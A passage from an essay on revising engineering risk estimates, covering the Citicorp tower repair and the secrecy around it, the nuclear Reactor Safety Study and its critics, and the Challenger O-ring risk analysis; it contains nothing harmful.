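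Welders reinforced more than 200 joints with steel plates two inches thick and six feet long. Carpenters built plywood enclosures around the braces each evening, and the welders worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., seven days a week. LeMessurier chose the order of the repairs and kept recalculating how rare a storm would have to be to threaten the partly repaired tower. Robertson insisted on reviewing the rest of the structure. He had suspected the floors, but they turned out to be sound. He also ordered extra bracing in case the columns were slightly out of plumb.

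Forecasters supplied wind predictions four times a day, and strain gauges tracked the forces in the frame. The Red Cross, the police and the mayor's emergency office planned an evacuation of the surrounding neighbourhood. The Red Cross estimated that a collapse could kill up to 200,000 people. On 1 September, Hurricane Ella was heading for New York. LeMessurier reported that the most critical joints were finished and that the tower, with its damper working, could survive a 200-year storm. Ella turned out to sea. When welding ended in October, the estimate had risen to a 700-year storm, even without the damper.

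### Seventeen years of secrecy

LeMessurier gave the acting building commissioner and nine other city officials a full account on 8 August. The same day, Citicorp announced that engineers had recommended some extra welding and "have assured us that there is no danger". The bank attributed the work to new wind data. This was partly true, because Davenport's laboratory had slightly raised its estimate of likely wind speeds, and LeMessurier had passed that on as a possible cover story. The commissioner repeated the bank's explanation to reporters. A strike then shut the city's main newspapers until after the repairs ended.

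Vardaro defends the secrecy, arguing that mass hysteria would itself have been dangerous, and suggests that LeMessurier's duty to his client might override any duty to say more. The officials who could order an evacuation knew the facts. LeMessurier told an audience at MIT that "white lies at this point are entirely moral", because there was no point in terrorising people who didn't need to be terrorised.

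Kremer objects that tens of thousands of people in the 156 city blocks covered by the evacuation plan had no chance to decide for themselves whether to stay. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered a case closely resembling Citicorp in *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. It commended the structural engineer for reporting the fault promptly and designing a repair, and accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern. It still found that both the structural engineer and the city engineer had acted unethically, because for months only an untested evacuation plan protected the public. The board thought a carefully prepared announcement could have avoided panic.

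The critics have the better argument about the public statements. Fear of panic might justify a few days' delay while engineers prepare a plan, but it hardly justifies telling tenants there is no danger. The client's interests are a weak justification too, since NSPE puts public safety above confidentiality.

The silence towards other engineers is even harder to defend, because there was no risk of causing panic once the welding was done. In April 1995, weeks before the New Yorker article, LeMessurier presented a paper on his 40 years in wind engineering that discussed Citicorp at length but left out the crisis. If quartering winds endangered towers of this kind, other designers needed to know. Dat Duthinh, a research engineer at the US standards institute NIST, complains in a 2019 article for Engineers Ireland that LeMessurier never sought a change to New York's code and released neither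 his internal report nor the wind-tunnel results, so nobody could independently check whether the alarm was justified.

### The defeater is challenged

To get around the missing data, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, used measurements from a Japanese wind tunnel, where 500 sensors on a model of similar proportions had each recorded the pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. They calculated the forces on a Citicorp-like frame at each of the 30,000 instants and found corner winds less demanding than face winds. The overturning moment from a corner wind was about 20% lower in the direction of the wind and about 50% lower across it. In the chevron braces they examined, a face wind used 72 to 82% of capacity and a corner wind 53 to 61%.

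In NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh concludes that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, it was safe in quartering winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. One reason is that air streaming past a flat face sheds swirls that shake the tower from side to side, and this motion dominated the response to head-on winds. This conclusion rebuts LeMessurier's claim that quartering winds were worse and supports the judgment that McNamara remembered from the original design.

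After gaining access to the 1975 wind-tunnel results, Duthinh suggested in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* that LeMessurier's error was to add the effects of wind on two adjacent faces as if both were steady and perfectly correlated. Real wind loads fluctuate, and their peaks seldom coincide. This objection is an undercutting defeater for LeMessurier's method.

The reanalysis has defeaters of its own. Park and colleagues had no complete blueprints and modelled a tower in open country, without the buildings that surround Citicorp. The 1975 tests included those buildings and, by LeMessurier's own account, also showed larger toppling moments from face winds, which removes some of that doubt. But Duthinh finds it surprising that LeMessurier made such an error after consulting Davenport, who had developed methods for handling random wind loads. Duthinh also cites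 the current American standard, under which engineers apply 75% of each load when winds act along both axes together. This supports him less than it seems to, because in a brace where the two effects add, the combined force is 150% of the force from one face wind alone, a larger increase than LeMessurier's 40%. The standard's rule is only a rough allowance, though, so it doesn't refute the detailed analysis.

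The reanalysis compares wind directions and does not examine the bolts Citicorp actually had. Duthinh's conclusion applies only if the tower was safe in face winds, and LeMessurier's second discovery was that the joints lacked the required margin even in face winds. In Vardaro's example, a face wind that pulls 10% harder than expected raises the force on the bolts from 400 to 600. The 16-year figure now looks unreliable, especially since engineers in the 1970s lacked even modestly reliable statistics on hurricane winds, as Park and colleagues point out. The case for strengthening the joints still holds in part. In August 1978, with hurricanes forming, spending a few million dollars on welding was a sensible response to a calculation that might have been wrong.

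### Why the estimate could be revised

LeMessurier could reopen the question because the structure was his, and he could tell the city that the mistake was his office's. It was much less clear who was responsible for the bolts. *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of Greenburg's book in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record, reports that LeMessurier said he never knew who had done the calculations for the change. Nobody punished him for coming forward. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the construction work, asked, "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?" Citicorp settled for the $2 million LeMessurier's insurer would pay, although he said the bank had estimated its costs at $4.3 million. The insurer later lowered his premium.

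Other people could also repeat the calculation. Hartley did so with drawings and the methods she had learned as an undergraduate, and Davenport's laboratory had kept its files and magnetic tapes. Forty years later, NIST's engineers could test the same claim with a Japanese dataset and blueprints from a Princeton library. They might have done it much sooner if LeMessurier had released his evidence.

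The repair was easier partly because of luck. LeMessurier had wanted the braces on the outside of the tower, where people could admire them, but the architect, Hugh Stubbins, insisted on hiding them behind the façade. Welders could therefore reach the joints from inside the offices by lifting carpet and removing plasterboard. Each plate they finished made the occupied building a little stronger.

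## The Reactor Safety Study: the estimated frequency of a nuclear core melt

LeMessurier could trace the danger at Citicorp Center to one kind of joint, whereas a serious accident at a nuclear power station usually requires several of its thousands of valves, pumps and relays to fail together. Engineers most fear a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts and can release its radioactivity. Even after the reactor is shut down, the fuel must be cooled to prevent a melt, because the radioactive fragments left over from fission keep giving off heat.

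Until the 1970s, estimates of the probability of a core melt were little more than guesses. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

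In 1972 the commission brought in Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a proper calculation. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the older commission's regulatory work in January 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its document number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated the frequency of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, roughly fifty times the figure from the poll.

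The team used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list accident sequences, estimate the probability of each step and add up the results. The team took the main techniques from the Defense Department and NASA. Researchers have recently adapted PRA for AI.

### From a broken pipe to a probability

A PRA starts from initiating events, the mishaps that can set off an accident. Some are leaks in the cooling system, ranging from a small crack to a burst main pipe. Others are transients, which are disturbances, such as a loss of grid power, that may require the reactor to shut down. In the 1970s, a plant had about ten transients a year.

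An event tree traces what can happen after an initiating event, such as a large pipe break. The tree branches on whether the plant still has electricity, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactivity from the air work, and whether the containment building stays sealed. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible sequences. Many make no sense because nothing else works without electricity, and removing them cuts the tree roughly in half.

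To find the probability at each fork, the team mostly used fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. For example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current that controls it fails. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the probability of losing power is about 2 in 1,000, nearly the sum of the two. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the station's diesel generators both fail, so those probabilities multiply, provided the two failures are independent. The analysts kept tracing causes until they reached parts with a known failure record. A typical tree had about 300 basic failures, and about 30,000 combinations of them could disable the system.

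Reactor records had too little data to estimate all the failure rates, so the team also used data from other industries. The team's fault trees included human errors, which often mattered more than hardware failures. An operator might forget to open a manual valve once in 100 times, whereas the valve itself would stick about once in 10,000. The trees also included time lost to maintenance and testing. A pump taken out of service for one hour of testing a week is unavailable about 0.6% of the time (1/168).

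The team then used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data to draw consequence curves, which show how often accidents of at least a given size are expected to happen. It estimated the frequency of an accident that soon killed ten or more people at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one that killed 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million.

All of this depends on knowing when it is legitimate to multiply. Take an imaginary plant that loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. It has two backup trains (separate sets of pumps and pipes), each of which fails 1 time in 100, and the core melts only if both fail. If the trains fail independently, the frequency of a core melt is

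0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million per year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures have a cause that disables both trains, such as a fire in a shared cable room. These common-cause failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that a train fails on its own drops to 0.009, and the frequency becomes

0.01 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.0000108, or about 11 in a million per year.

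The result is about eleven times worse, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. A third identical train would seem to make the plant 100 times safer if the failures were independent, but the improvement is only about 7% if the shared cause disables that train too. Evidence of a shared cause is therefore an undercutting defeater for a PRA, because the product of the failure rates can be badly wrong even when each rate is right.

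### The estimate and its bounds

Rasmussen's team analysed two American plants in detail, one for each main design. They estimated 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for the pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and 3 for the boiling-water reactor. The team rounded the average to 5, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, the estimate implied a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year.

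PRA's first contribution to reactor safety was to show that the poll's reassuring estimate was too low. The estimate was low partly because experts had concentrated on the bursting of a large pipe, which the team found contributed only about a tenth of the total core melt frequency. Small leaks and transients were less dramatic but much more common, and they contributed most of the total.

As a check, the team noted that commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. This is weak support for the estimate of 1 in 20,000. If something has not happened in n years, we can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 1 in 670. The team also conceded that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every accident sequence. Rushby's critics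 raise the same difficulty about unknown hazards, and a reactor has far more places where one could be missed.

The executive summary was more reassuring. It put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite. That comparison left out later deaths from cancer. A separate table listed 170 fatal cancers a year after an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, which would total about 5,000 deaths over 30 years.

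### The Lewis review

The study drew criticism as soon as a draft appeared in 1974. L. Manning Muntzing, the government's director of regulation, told Rasmussen in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that his staff substantially agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the consequence calculations optimistic. Outsiders were harsher. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the NRC's position that the study had shown reactors to be safe. Morris Udall, chairman of the House committee that oversaw the NRC, also had misgivings, particularly about the executive summary.

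In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis, a physics professor in California. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called event trees and fault trees "sound" and recommended that the NRC use them more. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study's executive summary had given the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of 5 in either direction. The reviewers thought this too small but declined to offer a replacement. Lewis later said in an interview on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

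Their most damaging example concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻¹². If 1 in 100 single failures takes the other rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team had little basis for choosing between these, so it took the geometric mean:

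√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two numbers would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The discrepancy was much smaller for the shutdown system as a whole. An estimate based on the NRC staff's evidence from a real fault in a German reactor was only four to five times higher than the one in WASH-1400.

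In March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed that a common cause could disable several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to insulation around electrical cables. The systems failed together partly because builders had broken the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the only pump still adding water to the reactor was one meant for another purpose, but the operators improvised and saved the core.

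Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire, which put the chance that it would have melted the core at 1 in 300. Part of the calculation concerned four relief valves that had failed after those five and a half hours because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. The team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

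The fire also suggested that the study might be too pessimistic, since its event trees gave little credit for people's ability to improvise. The reviewers saw no way to weigh this against missing accident sequences and understated common-cause failures. Some thought unidentified sequences could raise the risk by a small multiple at most, but another reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

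Wider bounds would have affected the central estimate too. WASH-1400 often gave medians, but the number of accidents to expect depends on the mean. For a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability within a factor k of the median, the relation is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(k)/1.645

Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000. If k is 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,000. If k is 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median, or about 1 in 2,400. Someone who accepts the median but thinks the bounds are too narrow should therefore expect more melts.

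*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the nuclear industry's consultants at Science Applications, Inc., argued that the mean in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Critics who suspected the mean was too low also found the error bars too small, which makes that criticism hard to dismiss.

The reviewers also complained that WASH-1400 was "inscrutable". The report was nearly a foot thick, and a reader could hardly follow a single calculation through it, which frustrated the people best placed to find defeaters. The team had received about 90 letters of comment on the draft but had ignored or evaded some of the good objections.

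### Withdrawal of support, then Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. Its staff could send out copies only with the Lewis report and the policy statement attached. They could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Structural engineers treat notional probabilities in much the same way. The commission also supported wider use of PRA.

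The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's change of position is an unusually clear example of an institution revising an estimate. It acted because reviewers with access to the evidence had found undercutting defeaters, or reasons to doubt that the evidence supported the study's conclusions, and no reactor had melted in the meantime. It kept the parts of the study that survived the review. However, it appointed the reviewers only after pressure from Congress, and its 1975 press release had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

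Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument misled the operators into thinking the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

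Rasmussen's team had anticipated much of what happened at Three Mile Island. A transient turned into a small leak, and human error made it worse. The team had identified transients, small leaks and human error as important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave them too little attention in its research and regulation. Maintenance workers had also left valves closed on both backup feedwater lines. The team had attributed 86% of the chance of losing the backup feedwater system after a small leak to human error or common causes. The closed valves mattered little in the accident, because an operator opened them after eight minutes.

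The Reactor Safety Study had not modelled well how operators might misunderstand an accident and switch off working equipment. Its trees mostly included operators who forgot a step or did it wrongly. Lewis and his colleagues had warned that operators could make an accident much worse "in ways that are intrinsically hard to analyze". Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made this kind of mistake in 1977, when they cut back the emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open, but they realised in time. The operators in Pennsylvania never received a warning about that incident.

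The Reactor Safety Study was too pessimistic about the consequences of core melting. Because partial melting was difficult to calculate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts assumed that any melting would become complete and that the fuel would melt through the reactor vessel and the concrete below. At Three Mile Island, the vessel held and the release of radioactivity was small.

The accident also suggested that the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too low, though a single event could not prove it. American power reactors had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the chance of a melt in that time was about 2% at the central estimate and about 11% at the study's upper bound.

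### NUREG-1150 and the published judgments of experts

In December 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed NUREG-1150, a five-plant study that replaced WASH-1400. Two of the five, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, were the plants that Rasmussen's team had analysed. This time the commission had the 1989 draft peer reviewed before completing the study, because it planned to base its severe-accident policy partly on the results.

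The biggest change was in how the analysts used opinion. Every PRA needs it, and Lewis and his colleagues had accepted subjective probabilities as necessary. They objected that readers of WASH-1400 often could not tell a measured failure rate from a judgment. NUREG-1150 used formal expert elicitation for questions that mattered to the result and that data could not answer, such as whether the containment would survive if molten fuel burst out of the vessel under pressure.

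The analysts recruited panels from laboratories, universities and industry, and trained the members to express uncertainty as probabilities. The experts studied the question and discussed the evidence together, then each separately gave a probability distribution with written reasons. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights, so disagreement between experts widened the combined distribution. They then ran the whole model many times on a computer, drawing a new value for each uncertain quantity on each run, and published the spread of the results.

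For accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant, the estimated mean frequency of core damage at Surry was about 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of about 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. WASH-1400 had estimated 6 in 100,000 for the same plant, and its uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction gave a range of similar width. On this narrow point, WASH-1400 was more accurate than its critics might have expected.

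The Reactor Safety Study did worse on the risks it left out. It concluded that fires contributed almost nothing to the risk, which Lewis and his colleagues did not believe. NUREG-1150 estimated the frequency of core damage from fires at Peach Bottom at about 2 in 100,000 per year, four times the figure for failures inside the plant's own systems. For earthquakes, it published separate results based on the estimates of two groups of specialists, who disagreed widely about how often strong earthquakes occur.

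Expert elicitation does not create data, and the experts on a panel can all overlook the same thing. But it lets an outsider see which judgment the estimate most depends on and why the expert made it, and then challenge that judgment, whereas readers of WASH-1400 first had to find the judgment themselves.

### Comparing the estimates with the record

By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time the cores of five large reactors melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the WASH-1400 estimate of one per 20,000. But the strength of this evidence depends on what one counts. The last column of the table below gives the chance of seeing at least the number of melts in each row if the WASH-1400 estimate were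 correct and melts were independent.

| What to count | Melts | Reactor-years (rough) | Expected melts | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Worldwide, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| United States only | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

The first row overstates the evidence, because the three melts at Fukushima had one cause and were not independent. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never considered. The team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was for the first hundred or so American plants, so the American record is the fairest test of it. That record is compatible with the estimate, but also with much higher and lower rates, since one event in 5,000 reactor-years gives a 90% confidence interval from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

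Others would also count the accidents at an experimental reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, in which some fuel melted. Defenders of lower estimates point out that operators got better training and instruments after Three Mile Island, so an average over all the years may overstate the danger of a plant running today.

This argument is reasonable, but every accident has peculiar causes, so anyone who sets accidents aside once their causes are known will always be left with a reassuring record. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the grid and a tsunami then flooded most of the emergency diesel generators, so one natural disaster knocked out both sources of alternating current. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts had judged in 1975 that tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk, because designers already had to allow for them. In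 1978, Lewis and his colleagues listed tsunamis among the common causes that needed their own defence.

Operating experience can more easily show that an estimate was overconfident than establish the correct frequency. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the Reactor Safety Study with experience from commercial and naval reactors and concluded that the study's core-melt probability "cannot be an underestimation". A few thousand reactor-years were too few to support so firm a conclusion, and the Fukushima accident thirty years later made it look even weaker.

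### PRA in current regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment. Operators keep a "living" probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which they revise as equipment, procedures and failure data change. American rules require the owners of newly licensed plants to upgrade their PRAs at least every four years. Engineering societies have written a standard for what a PRA must contain, and reviewers from outside the plant check the analysis against it and record shortcomings for the owner to resolve.

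A PRA can still omit a hazard because nobody asked the analysts to cover it. The Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that plant risk studies considered only damage to the core and left out the used fuel that plants store in pools of water. Rasmussen's team did consider the pools, but judged an accident there unlikely because staff would have to ignore alarms and a falling water level for about two weeks.

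To guard against such omissions, the NRC does not base its decisions on the calculation alone. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers plant owners who use a PRA to support a change to their licence, such as permission to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer repairs. The guide treats an increase in core-damage frequency of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year as very small. It allows increases of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and normally rules out larger increases.

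The owner must also monitor the effects of the change and preserve safety margins and defence in depth, the practice of keeping several different barriers between the fuel and the public. No calculated risk, however small, could justify removing the diesel generators, because the NRC's design rules require a plant to have its own emergency power as well as a connection to the grid.

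## The Space Shuttle: failure estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000

NASA helped develop the techniques behind PRA but largely stopped using them for its own crewed spacecraft. Its chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress in 1986 that risk estimates for the Apollo missions had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. For the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, the agency relied on engineering judgment instead.

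On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that people working on the Shuttle disagreed about the risk of such a loss by a factor of a thousand.

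### Two estimates of one risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of failure ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

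Earlier rockets had failed much more often than once in 100,000 flights. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. His count included the first few flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He allowed that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. A Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

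NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Silveira's testimony supports the second reading, because he called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective". Setting a design objective isn't evidence that engineers have met it.

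A federal panel that reviewed launches of nuclear power supplies had already challenged the figure of 1 in 100,000. Using the record of 1,903 launches, its analysts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, still far more optimistic than Ullian's count. The panel told NASA that the data did not support an estimate as low as NASA's, and the two sides were still arguing when Challenger flew.

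Estimates for the Shuttle's three main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of an engine-related failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the engine test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of these failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is one in 500 uses of an engine. Three engines would triple the risk, but the Shuttle could survive some failures. Feynman therefore took 1 in 500 per flight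 as the minimum risk, before adding the risk from known but unfixed faults.

The table shows that Rocketdyne's engineers gave estimates closer to management's than to those of the engineers at Marshall, so the split between engineers and managers was less neat than Feynman's summary suggests. Feynman (1987) also describes asking three engineers and a manager at Marshall, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a failure. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he gave the chance of success as "100 percent", then added "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

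Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the 3/n rule, that record could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8. The loss on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence for judging between the two estimates. The chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025% if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

### Seal erosion counted as a safety margin

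Morton Thiokol built each of the shuttle's boosters from steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches.

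More erosion followed in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA accepted the difference of 0.005 inches as a safety margin and kept flying.

Officials deciding whether Challenger was safe to fly pointed out that erosion on a previous flight had gone only a third of the way to the O-ring's centre. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the centre, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge. A bridge with a safety factor of three should take no damage under normal traffic, because the extra strength is meant for overloads and hidden flaws. If normal traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

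The erosion was an undercutting defeater because the case for the joint assumed that the joint worked as designed, and the burned rubber showed that it didn't. Some margin might have remained if engineers had understood what controlled the depth of the erosion, but the depth varied between flights and between joints for reasons they couldn't explain. Feynman found that the formula for predicting erosion was off by a factor of two for some of the data it was fitted to.

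In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches. According to the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988), that was nearly twice the supposed maximum, and experiments had shown that a ring would fail to seal once it had eroded by 0.15 inches. The second ring held, though the gas damaged it too.

NASA had good reason not to rely on the second ring. Thiokol's analysis predicted that pressure would close the joints between segments, but a 1977 test showed that pressure opened them. This could lift the second ring off its seat just when the first one failed, so a single cause could make both seals fail. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped treating the second ring as a dependable backup, and three months later it waived its own rule requiring one. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work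 in all but the worst cases.

Feynman saw standards slip in the same way with the main engines. American aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many blades, but its defenders argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

### The chart that left out the undamaged flights

The night before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of 31°F. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold, stiff rubber rings would not spring back fast enough to seal the joints. In a three-hour teleconference, NASA and Thiokol discussed a chart of the number of damaged rings against temperature. The chart included only the seven flights with damage. The coldest of these flights had the most damaged rings, but one at 75°F had two, so the points formed a rough U and people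 concluded that temperature had no visible effect.

The chart left out the 16 flights without damage because they seemed to contribute no information about temperature. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley re-examined the question in a 1989 article, and Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints their introduction with both versions of the chart. The version with all 23 flights shows a clear pattern, with damaged rings on all four launches below 65°F but on only 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. Cherry adds that the incomplete chart might have led to the right answer if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

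Some of the engineers argued for a delay anyway, on physical grounds. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, recounts that company executives and Marshall project managers rejected the delay. Thiokol's final recommendation to launch described the temperature data as "not conclusive". That description was fair, but it was a poor reason to launch, because a safety case has to show that an operation is safe. The engineers were in effect being asked to prove that this one was dangerous.

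### The predicted risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with a measured quantity. The National Academies' appendix works through a similar model using the same flights. If p is the chance that gas erodes the first ring in a joint between segments, and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, then for boosters that had passed the usual leak test

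ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

The model gives each joint about a 3% chance of erosion at 70°F, 33% at 53°F, and 95% at 31°F. A Shuttle had six such joints, so the model predicts two eroded joints at 53°F, which is what engineers found after the coldest flight.

Erosion alone would not destroy a Shuttle. The gas also had to blow past the first ring, which happened in 7 of 24 cases of erosion, and then damage the second, which happened in 2 of those 7. Multiplying these gives

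0.95 × 7/24 × 2/7 = 0.08 per joint.

The last step was the failure of the damaged second ring. This had never happened, so its probability could only come from engineering judgment. If the damaged ring fails a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one of the six joints leaks is about 11%. In 1985 a Thiokol engineer had called the outcome in such a case a "jump ball". If that means an even chance, the chance of a leak is about 22%. Dalal and his co-authors put the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

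None of these numbers is precise. The model had to extrapolate to 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and the 90% interval for erosion at 31°F ran from 50% to 100%. The analysts also knew by then which variable to examine. In 1984 engineers had instead suspected the leak test, because NASA had raised its pressure and the air seemed to blow holes in the putty. But engineers had also raised temperature as a concern before the launch, without the benefit of hindsight. When the National Academies' committee included both temperature and leak-test pressure in its model, only temperature had a clear effect.

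A 13% risk also means that Challenger's seals would probably have held. *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, a 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, complained that people who once thought the Shuttle perfect now believed that Challenger had been certain to fail. If Challenger had returned safely, anyone who wanted to launch on another freezing morning could have cited the flight as proof that the cold was harmless.

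### NASA's estimates in hindsight

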